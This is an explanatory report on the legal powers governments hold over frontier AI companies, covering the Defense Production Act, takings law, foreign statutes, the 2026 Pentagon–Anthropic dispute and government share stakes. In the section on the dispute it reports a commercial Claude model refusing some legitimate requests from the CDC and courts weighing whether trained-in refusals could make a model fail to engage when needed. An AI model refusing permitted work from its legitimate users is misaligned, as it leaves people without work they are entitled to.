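With enough money, a government can solve several of the problems that keep public laboratories behind. It can pay competitive salaries and buy a large cluster, with enough spare compute for the experiments that precede a final run. It can also fund several approaches at once, as the Manhattan Project did with uranium and plutonium, so that one failure doesn't stop the programme.

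Money is less useful where supply takes years to expand. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* identified the main limits on making more AI chips as advanced packaging, which joins a chip to its memory, and the production of high-bandwidth memory. A government could pay for more factories, but until they opened it could only outbid companies for the existing output or order suppliers to serve it first. Epoch AI estimates that new power stations need three to five years of planning. A state can speed this up with priority orders and faster permits, though how much is uncertain.

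Some work also has to happen in sequence, because the result of each small trial run affects the next experiment. Berg and Ho suggest that this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more people than expected. A programme that tried to make its runs a hundred times larger in one step would either skip most of these tests or spend much of its time on them.

A government would find it hardest to quickly acquire a team that already knows how to build frontier models. High pay could attract many individual members, but they would have to rebuild their tools and working habits in a new organisation while their former companies kept advancing. Contracts with the leading developers would avoid that loss, but the government would then be paying companies already at the frontier to move faster, and would still need them for the next model.

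## What powers does the law give a state over an AI company?

A government that wants a company's AI on its own terms needs a legal power that covers the specific thing it seeks. Legislators wrote most of these powers for factories, raw materials and company takeovers, so the powers cover some parts of AI better than others. US law matters most because American companies lead the field.

### The Defense Production Act

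Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 for the Korean War. The original Act let the government requisition property and settle labour disputes. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let both powers expire in 1953, along with powers over prices, wages and credit. So the president can't use today's Act to seize a company.

The main remaining powers of compulsion are in Title I of the Defense Production Act. The priority power puts government orders ahead of everyone else's, and agencies use it routinely, including for software. For AI, as Rozenshtein explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), it would give the government first access to the service that other customers already get. If those customers suffer delays, the Act protects the company from their claims for damages.

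Title I also lets the president require a company to accept a contract it is capable of fulfilling. He can also allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence needs. During the Korean War, officials used this allocation power to ration copper and aluminium between military and civilian producers. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who found that governments have barely used the power since. Courts have therefore had little chance to define its limits.

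The allocation power might cover compute, since data centres are facilities and cloud computing is a service. A president could try to use it to assign most of the country's AI chips to a single project. But to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must first find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that meeting defence needs any other way would disrupt civilian supply badly enough to cause real hardship. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) treats these findings as a condition for using Title I at all, but the statute requires them only for controlling a civilian market. A president would probably need them to pool the country's chips, but not to place an order for one company's model.

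Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the president demand information from anyone if he considers it necessary for administering the Act. President Biden used this power in an order, later rescinded by President Trump, that made AI developers report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. The maximum fine for refusing is $10,000, which is trivial for a frontier developer, but a refusal can also bring up to a year in prison.

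Title III lets the government support production with loans, purchases and subsidies. In October 2026 the government put $42 million towards a gas pipeline, as Roll Call reported in *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). The defence department also relied on Title III in 2025 to buy $400 million of stock in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, although the Act doesn't explicitly authorise buying shares.

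Most of these powers expire unless Congress renews them, which it has done at least 53 times. They lapsed in October and November 2025. In early September 2026 Trump signed a stopgap spending law that renewed them again. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), set the new expiry date at 11 December. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defence production among the programmes the signed law extended. The powers were therefore still in force at the start of December, but were due to expire within days. Another stopgap seemed inevitable, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*, though party leaders had not agreed on one.

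A House bill would renew the Act until September 2031 and allow priority orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by August nobody had introduced a Senate version. The restriction may be weaker than it looks, because the president can declare a national emergency himself.

### Supplying a model and retraining it

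In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, whose contract barred the Pentagon from using its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein argued the next day that whether this would be legal depends on exactly what the government demands.

The government might demand the existing model without Anthropic's contractual limits on its use. It would argue that this changes only the terms of sale, not the model's weights or abilities, and that the power to allocate services on "conditions" covers such a change. Anthropic would reply that its usage limits are part of the service and that, because it sells Claude to nobody without them, the government is asking for a product that doesn't exist. The regulations help Anthropic somewhat, since a supplier may reject a priority order from a buyer who won't meet its regular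 terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can override that. Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation wording arguably favours the government. Charlie Bullock, who has also analysed how the Act applies to AI, thinks neither side has "a slam dunk".

The government might also order Anthropic to retrain Claude so that it no longer refuses certain requests. A retrained model looks much more like a new product. Some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, believe they can force companies to accept contracts for things they don't normally make. Baker disagrees, arguing that Congress would have needed to write such a sweeping power into the Act clearly. By default, the regulations also let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply. Courts have also become warier of broad readings. Under the "major questions" doctrine, judges expect clear wording from Congress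 before they let officials claim vast powers, and the Supreme Court recently used the doctrine against Trump's emergency tariffs. The government's best textual argument is that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology.

The closest precedent is the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. In one case, a magistrate judge in New York refused, finding that Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural law that only fills gaps in other laws, so the government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic could also argue on free-speech grounds that choosing how a model behaves is like editing, and that the state can't make it express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some algorithmic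 selection of content is protected speech, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends.

An order to switch off the filters a developer runs around a model would fall somewhere between these two demands, since it would change the system but not the weights. A government with a copy of the weights could do the retraining itself. But Anthropic sells access to Claude, not copies of it, so it could argue that a demand for the weights is also a demand for a new product.

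### What the president can do alone

In April 1952, during the Korean War and with a steel strike about to begin, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over and run most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' managers to carry on under his direction. The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

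Justice Black's opinion for the court held that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure. Truman's role as commander-in-chief did not let him seize private property at home to keep factories running. The Defense Production Act still allowed requisitions in 1952, but the government admitted that it had not met the statutory conditions for a seizure, and complained that the Act's procedure was too slow for the crisis.

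Lawyers today rely more on Justice Jackson's separate opinion, which sorts presidential actions into three categories:

- When Congress has authorised an action, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its maximum.
- When Congress has neither granted nor denied a power, he acts in a "zone of twilight", where the result depends on events and circumstances.
- When he acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, his power is "at its lowest ebb".

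Jackson put the steel seizure at the lowest ebb, because Congress had already passed laws on seizing property and Truman had not followed them.

If Congress passed an act authorising the takeover of an AI company, the president's power would be at its maximum. The company could still claim compensation or argue that parts of the act violated free speech, but it would struggle to show that the president lacked authority.

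Without such an act, a takeover would probably belong at the lowest ebb, because Congress has legislated in detail on how a president may direct industry and has let the power to requisition property lapse. The president's lawyers would argue that it belongs in the zone of twilight instead. They could point out that letting a power expire is different from forbidding it, and that Congress has never voted on whether to allow the seizure of an AI company. That argument isn't hopeless, but a court would have to treat Congress as silent on the question despite all its legislation on directing industry.

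The president might use an older power, in a section of the 1948 draft law that is still on the statute book. It lets the president place compulsory orders for articles or materials that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces, and seize a plant if its owner refuses such an order. This would count as authority from Congress, but it fits AI badly. A model with millions of civilian users isn't exclusively for the armed forces, though a special military version could be. The "plant" is also often a data centre owned by a cloud company that hasn't refused any order.

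### What the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Courts usually set this at market value, meaning what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller.

Much of what a frontier developer owns is secret information, and *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data on its pesticides. The agency could use the data when it judged rival companies' applications, and could publish some of them. The Supreme Court held that whether this was a taking depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected. From 1972 to 1978 the law promised confidentiality to companies that marked their data as secret, so using or disclosing data submitted in those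 years could be a taking. There was no taking of data submitted before 1972, when Monsanto had no such promise, or after 1978, when the law stated how the agency would use the data and Monsanto submitted them anyway.

Weights and training methods that a developer keeps secret would very probably qualify as property under this test. But the ruling also suggests that the state could obtain some secrets more cheaply. If Congress required developers to hand over certain secrets to get a licence to sell frontier models, a developer that applied afterwards would have a weak claim to compensation. It would still have a claim for secrets it had already handed over under a promise of confidentiality.

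Buying a whole company would be extremely expensive. Anthropic's reported valuation when it listed its shares in November 2026 was $1.3 trillion. Senate appropriators' defence bill for 2027 comes to $1.07 trillion, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*:

$1.3 trillion ÷ $1.07 trillion ≈ 1.2

So Anthropic would cost nearly 15 months of US defence spending. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) explains that the administration had asked for more, with $1.1 trillion in the regular budget and $350 billion through a separate process. Congress had approved neither by mid-November. Even if it granted the full $1.45 trillion, Anthropic would cost about 90 per cent of a year's budget. In February, when Hegseth made his threat, Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) described Anthropic as a $380 billion company,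 about 36 per cent of the Senate's figure.

The comparison overstates the burden in one respect, because the government would own a business with revenue and could resell it if it kept its value, whereas defence spending goes on weapons that wear out, fuel and wages. The government could not easily lower the price by announcing a takeover and waiting for the shares to fall, because courts try to ignore changes in value caused by the government's own project.

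A state could pay less by taking less than the whole company outright. It could run the company for a few months and return it, or copy the weights and leave the company with its customers. Compensation depends mainly on what the owner loses, so a secret copy for government use might cost fairly little, while passing the weights to competitors would cost more because it would destroy much of their value. Congress has allowed the US government to use any patented invention without permission, and the owner can only sue for reasonable compensation. No equivalent law covers trade secrets.

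Forbidding something can also cost a government less than acquiring it. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered most American gold mines to close, hoping the miners would move to mines producing copper and other metals needed for the war. The owners sued, and in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) the Supreme Court held that the government owed them nothing because it had not occupied or used the mines. By the same reasoning, a wartime ban on private training runs above a certain size might require little or no compensation, although it would not give the government a model.

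### When Congress created a monopoly

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 went much further than an order or a purchase. It created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the Manhattan Project's plants and laboratories. The commission became the sole owner of fissile material in the United States and of the facilities for producing it, except small research facilities. The Act abolished patents on atomic weapons and on producing fissile material, and promised compensation to their holders. It also created a category of secrets called "restricted data", which covered weapon design and the production of fissile material. Under a rule lawyers call "born secret", such information was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even a private scientist with no government contract.

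The commission still relied on contractors, as the Manhattan Project had. Congress began to loosen the monopoly in 1954, when it let companies own nuclear reactors under licence. Ten years later, it allowed private ownership of reactor fuel.

A similar law for AI would put the president's authority at Jackson's maximum, but Congress would start from a very different position than it did in 1946. The government then already owned almost everything the monopoly covered, so it had few owners to compensate. AI companies own or rent their chips, and hundreds of millions of people use their products. Fissile material was also scarce and hard to make, whereas researchers have published most of the basic methods of AI.

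A "born secret" rule for training methods would probably meet a free-speech challenge as well. In 1979 the government used the Atomic Energy Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A judge blocked the article for several months. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the Act's "born secret" rule is constitutional.

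### Britain, the Netherlands and China

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers examine deals in which someone acquires control of a company, for example by going above 25 per cent of its shares, or acquires a sensitive asset such as software or a design. AI is one of the sectors in which buyers of companies must notify the government and wait for approval. Ministers can attach conditions, block a deal or unwind it afterwards. In 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing. The Act applies only to acquisitions made since November 2020. Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, so Britain cannot use the Act to take it back.

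The British government has stronger powers in an emergency. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations to requisition or confiscate property, with or without compensation, if a war or another serious threat makes this necessary. The regulations lapse within a week unless Parliament approves them. Parliament can also legislate quickly. In April 2025 it passed a law in one day that let ministers direct steel companies, to keep British Steel's blast furnaces running. British courts can't strike down an act of Parliament the way the US Supreme Court can strike down an act of Congress.

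The Dutch Goods Availability Act of 1952 aims to keep essential goods available in an emergency. The government first used it in September 2025, against Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. The minister's order let him block or reverse company decisions he considered harmful, but it did not change the company's ownership, and normal production could continue. A power like this could stop an AI developer from moving its chips or know-how abroad. It is less clear that it would cover a model, because weights and cloud services may not count as "goods".

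Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work. The Data Security Law of 2021 adds a duty to cooperate when security agencies need data for national security or criminal investigations. Both laws require agencies to act "in accordance with law", and Chinese officials deny that they force companies to spy abroad. Outside lawyers disagree about how much the wording demands. In practice, China differs from the United States more in its courts than in the wording of its laws. Anthropic can ask an independent judge to suspend an order within days, but a Chinese developer has no comparable way to resist a demand from the security services. These demands are secret, so outsiders can't tell how often the state makes them or what companies hand over.

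China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 allows the state to requisition civilian property if it declares a mobilisation, and requires it to pay compensation afterwards. During a mobilisation, the state can also call on men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 for defence work.

### Assets and labour

| Law | Assets | Labour |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (US) | Products, services and possibly compute, but not ownership | Binds the company; employees can resign |
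| 1948 draft law's seizure section (US) | Plants whose owners refuse certain military orders | None |
| Atomic Energy Act of 1946 (US) | Fissile material, plants, patents and information | Secrecy duties, but no duty to work |
| National Security and Investment Act (UK) | Companies and assets that change hands | None |
| Civil Contingencies Act (UK) | Almost any property, temporarily | Cannot impose military service or ban strikes |
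| Goods Availability Act (Netherlands) | Goods, and company decisions that affect them | None |
| National Intelligence Law (China) | Whatever help the agencies need | Covers citizens as well as organisations |
| National Defence Mobilisation Law (China) | Civilian property, with compensation | Most adults, after a mobilisation |

American and European law lets a state take control of chips, buildings, files and contracts far more easily than it lets a state force people to work. The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bans involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime. An order to Anthropic under the Defense Production Act binds the company, but a researcher who objects can resign. California, where several frontier developers are based, also refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds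 Britain and the Netherlands, prohibits forced labour too, with exceptions for military service and for emergencies that threaten the life or well-being of the community.

Conscription is the main exception in the United States, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1918 that a military draft is not involuntary servitude. In principle Congress could draft AI researchers and assign them to a government laboratory. Congress has been reluctant to use the draft this way. In May 1946 Truman asked for power to draft railway workers who were on strike against the government, and the House agreed within hours, but the Senate refused. A draft of specialists would miss many foreign researchers, since people on temporary work visas are exempt from the current draft system.

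Governments can more easily restrict what people do with their knowledge than make them keep working. Secrecy laws can punish a researcher who takes restricted information to a rival, and export controls can stop her from sharing technical details with foreigners, but neither obliges her to stay in her job. Truman's seizure of the steel mills also depended on the workers' willingness to stay. The union's members kept working under government control because they expected it to bring them a raise, and they went on strike for 53 days when the Supreme Court returned the mills to their owners.

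## What did the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic show?

The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic but never did. Instead, it shut the company out of military work, and federal courts have disagreed about whether that was legal. Exclusion is a much weaker measure than a takeover, but the dispute is the clearest example of what happens when a government tries to force terms on an unwilling frontier developer.

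### From contract to ultimatum

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest public account of what followed. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let military users analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations with Claude, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets on their own.

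In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

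Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If the company refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

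About an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The two sides did not reach a deal, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts.

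### The case for each side

The Pentagon argues that commanders need to know in advance what their tools will do, and that elected leaders, not a company, should decide how the country fights. Michael said Anthropic had told the department in December that it would have to call the company for permission whenever it wanted an exception to the limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) thought the designation was illegal, but they accept in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* that a supplier that can restrict uses during an operation is a weak point.

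The evidence for an immediate danger was thin. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. Amodei had also confirmed before the ban that the company had no objection to the operation in question. The Pentagon's worry about refusals that Anthropic trains into a model is more serious. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and nobody suggested malice. The incident shows that a model can obstruct a legitimate government user without anyone at the company deciding to intervene.

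Anthropic argues that the Pentagon could have bought from another company but instead punished it for its opinions. Amodei had called for limits on AI in surveillance and weapons in an essay in January and a newspaper interview in February. When they announced the ban, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal". Neither announcement described a technical flaw in Claude. But the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic through years of similar advocacy, and broke with it only when the company refused a specific contract term.

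### Two statutes

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws that let the government exclude risky suppliers. Endrias and Rozenshtein found only one earlier publicly reported use of either law, a 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. They knew of no American company that the government had designated before.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
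| Origin | Defence legislation of 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the risk consists of | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| What the Pentagon used it for | To bar Anthropic from supplying national security systems | To remove Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it |
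| Notice to the company | The statute requires none | Normally 30 days, with a chance to respond |
| Result in court | Anthropic won on 27 August | The government won, 2 to 1, on 25 September |

Both laws require the Pentagon to find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Under section 4713, Hegseth skipped the notice period by declaring an urgent national security interest.

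### Why the courts split

Lin ruled on the section 3252 designation and on the wider bans. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after the public announcements. In it, he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. The government later backed away from this warning and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

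Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in section 3252, which concerns sabotage and subversion by an adversary. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it the hearing that the Fifth Amendment requires. Hegseth had no authority to bar contractors from doing non-military business with Anthropic. But Lin accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers, so her ruling did not require it to buy Claude.

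The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the section 4713 case, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion. According to the National Law Review, the majority based its decision on the word "manipulate", which it held does not require a bad motive. The judges in the majority therefore found that Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design and operation by training it to refuse certain tasks. Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage" when needed, according to MeriTalk.

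The majority also accepted that it was reasonable to stop using Claude entirely, because reviewing each use separately would have been slow, costly and uncertain. On free speech, it found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's advocacy. It also found that a chance to contest the decision afterwards satisfied the Fifth Amendment, because the Pentagon needed to act quickly.

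Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that it covers only subversive or deceptive acts. She argued that Congress had foreign saboteurs in mind, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the defence secretary's terms or risk being designated a national security threat.

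The two rulings are compatible on what the statutes mean. The D.C. Circuit said Lin could reasonably find that Anthropic had no hostile motive, and held that section 4713 does not require one. The courts disagreed about free speech and due process, although they were considering much the same events. Lin also emphasised that Anthropic can't interfere with a model after delivery, while the D.C. Circuit majority was concerned about what the company trains into a model beforehand. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, but no test can cover every situation that might arise in a war.

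The majority has a good argument about who can pose a risk, since "any person" plainly includes an American company. Its reading of "manipulate" is harder to defend because it has no obvious limit, and every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The National Law Review points out that even a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay might now count as a supply-chain risk.

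On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). If the court refuses, Anthropic can still ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. A settlement did not look close. Two days after the government's filing, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*).

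### What the government got

The Pentagon wanted Claude without restrictions, but Anthropic kept both of its limits. The military then began removing the model, which its secretary had praised. The Pentagon did gain a favourable ruling on section 4713, which it can use against other suppliers that insist on limits it dislikes. The ruling could be a stronger threat against a small company that depends on defence contracts than it was against Anthropic.

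The government had trouble giving up Claude. CNBC reported that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. In April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment". By November he said only that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities", its supply chain or the tasks Anthropic refused to allow, which does not rule out other uses.

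OpenAI quickly took some of Anthropic's place. The day after Hegseth's announcement, it announced a contract to deploy its models on classified systems. OpenAI has since said in a statement of principles, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

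These limits sound much like those the Pentagon had just rejected. But Endrias and Rozenshtein note that the contract language OpenAI published may amount to little more than "all lawful use", because it ties the restrictions to laws and Pentagon policies that the government can change. If so, the Pentagon got the clause it wanted from a different supplier. If OpenAI's limits are instead as firm as Anthropic's were, the Pentagon accepted terms that it had punished Anthropic for insisting on, which would support Anthropic's claim of retaliation. Outsiders can't tell which reading is right without the full contract, and they can't tell how well OpenAI's models replaced Claude in classified work.

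Having several suppliers strengthened the Pentagon's position. Hegseth could do without Anthropic because other companies sold models good enough for most purposes. If one developer had a large lead, a government would have less reason to exclude it and more reason to compel it to cooperate, or to seize it.

### What the dispute cost Anthropic

Anthropic grew fast during the dispute, and its quarterly revenue more than tripled in the six months after the designation. *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), a news report on its stock market listing, puts revenue at $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* gives $11.56 billion for the second quarter and $16.96 billion for the third, which leaves about $4.7 billion for the first.

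Spread evenly over two years, the Pentagon agreement was worth at most $25 million a quarter, or about half of 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. The indirect losses were probably larger. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports Anthropic's claim that the exclusion damaged its reputation and cost it billions of dollars in lost business, though this is the company's own estimate. Some contractors may have dropped Claude altogether, because the ban covers anything they use in performing a military contract and it is unclear whether that includes, for example, an accounting tool built on Claude.

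The dispute did not deter investors for long. By the time of the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Anthropic's reported value had more than doubled since February, to over $900 billion. The majority cited this increase when it doubted that the designation had badly damaged the company's reputation. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised a record $81.3 billion. At the end of the first day it was worth $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion counting shares promised to staff, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*.

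The shares fell the next morning, when Michael gave his interview, but they had already dropped well below their peak the day before, so it's hard to say how much the interview contributed to the fall. Anthropic might have grown even faster without the exclusion, so the longer rise doesn't show that the exclusion was harmless. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company's prospectus listed government hostility as a business risk.

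Anthropic also never faced the full ban Hegseth had announced. Amazon and Google are both large Pentagon contractors, and they supply much of Anthropic's compute. If they had obeyed a ban on "any commercial activity" with the company, it could not have trained new models or served its customers. Lin blocked the wider bans with a preliminary injunction on 26 March, less than a month after the announcement, and made the protection permanent in August. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the narrower exclusion from military work, describing the threat to Anthropic as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic's Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*.

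So the government's strongest leverage was its power over Anthropic's suppliers, not its own spending on Claude. Anthropic's growth shows that a frontier developer with many private customers can survive losing the military as a customer, but is no evidence that it could survive losing its cloud providers.

### Exclusion without seizure

Endrias and Rozenshtein compared Hegseth's approach to the start of a partial nationalisation, in which the state seizes a technology or, failing that, destroys the company to deter others. The comparison fits the ban on all business with contractors better than the measures that survived in court. Anthropic kept its shares, weights and staff, and the government acquired nothing it could use to build a model.

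Because Hegseth never issued an order under the Defense Production Act, no court has decided whether the Act can override the limits in a developer's contract or make the developer retrain a model. Courts also have not had to decide what the government would owe for taking a frontier model. The dispute also suggests that having a working copy of Claude was not enough for the Pentagon. It was already running versions that Anthropic could not switch off, and the limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare were contractual. Breaking the contract would have allowed those uses only where the existing model could perform them and did not refuse, and the Pentagon would still have needed Anthropic for the next version.

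The dispute also did not test whether researchers would keep working for a company under government orders, and it gives only a hint of how they might react. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* includes a brief supporting Anthropic from OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity. Signing a brief is a much smaller step than resigning, but the signatories worked for Anthropic's competitors and might have been expected to welcome its exclusion.

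## How much control do states gain without ownership?

By the end of 2026 the US government had a say in who could use the newest AI models, although it had announced no stake in a frontier developer. Deric Cheng, who studies AI governance, predicted something like this in August 2024 under the name "soft nationalisation". He argued that officials would mostly want control where national security was at stake, for example over cyberattacks, weapons and China's access to the technology, and that they could get it without buying or seizing a company.

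Cheng described 13 sets of policy levers, ranging from ordinary regulation to something close to government command. A government could, for example, ask companies to report who uses their models, require them to vet those users, or forbid some users. Other levers cover a developer's management, compute, staff, research secrets and finances. Cheng expected officials to use more of these levers as their worries grew, and to take over whole companies only as a last resort. He thought that a takeover would be too expensive, that the leading laboratories were too entangled with their parent companies, and that American politicians were too attached to private competition.

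### Shares

That attachment has proved weaker than Cheng expected. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* cites a count by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, of stakes acquired in Trump's second term. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals, some for warrants (rights to buy shares later), and puts total spending at around $30 billion.

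The best-known stake is in the chipmaker Intel, which sold the US government 9.9 per cent of its shares for $8.9 billion in August 2025. A few days earlier, Trump had called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign. He then suggested the deal to Tan, who agreed. According to Mint, the value of the government's shares peaked at $61 billion and later fell to about $41 billion. The stake gives the government little power over Intel. The company said the government would have no board seat and would vote as Intel's board recommended, with limited exceptions. The government can also buy another 5 per cent if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-making business, which gives Intel a reason to keep its majority.

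In U.S. Steel, by contrast, the government has a single "golden share", which is worth little as an investment but lets the president veto certain decisions. The administration used that power to keep the company's unprofitable Illinois plant open. The size of a stake therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much control it gives.

Several people have proposed stakes in AI companies, but few have said what votes would come with them.

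| Stake | Votes and board seats | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% of Intel | No board seat; government votes with Intel's board, with limited exceptions | Agreed in August 2025 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, size unstated (Trump) | Not specified | No deal announced |
| 5% of each leading AI company (OpenAI, as reported) | No terms published | No deal announced |
| 50% of AI companies (Senator Bernie Sanders) | About half the votes, if the shares were ordinary ones | Not law |
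| Nvidia, size unstated (Trump) | Not specified | Under discussion |
| A small part of Sarvam AI (India, as reported) | No terms published | Unconfirmed |

Trump raised the idea on 5 June 2026, when he told reporters that stakes would make the companies "a partnership in this revolution". Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, notes that Sanders, a left-wing senator from Vermont, had made much the same case days earlier. But their versions would have very different effects. With half of a company's ordinary shares, the government could block any shareholder decision and, if the other owners were divided, make most decisions itself, which would be close to nationalisation in the usual sense.

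The 5 per cent proposal came from the industry. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that the leading AI companies each give a 5 per cent stake to US sovereign funds. As a motive, Kalash suggests that giving up a small stake may cost a company less than punitive regulation or a forced break-up. Anthropic was worth $1.3 trillion after its first day of trading, so a 5 per cent stake at that price would be worth $65 billion, about seven times what the government paid for its Intel shares.

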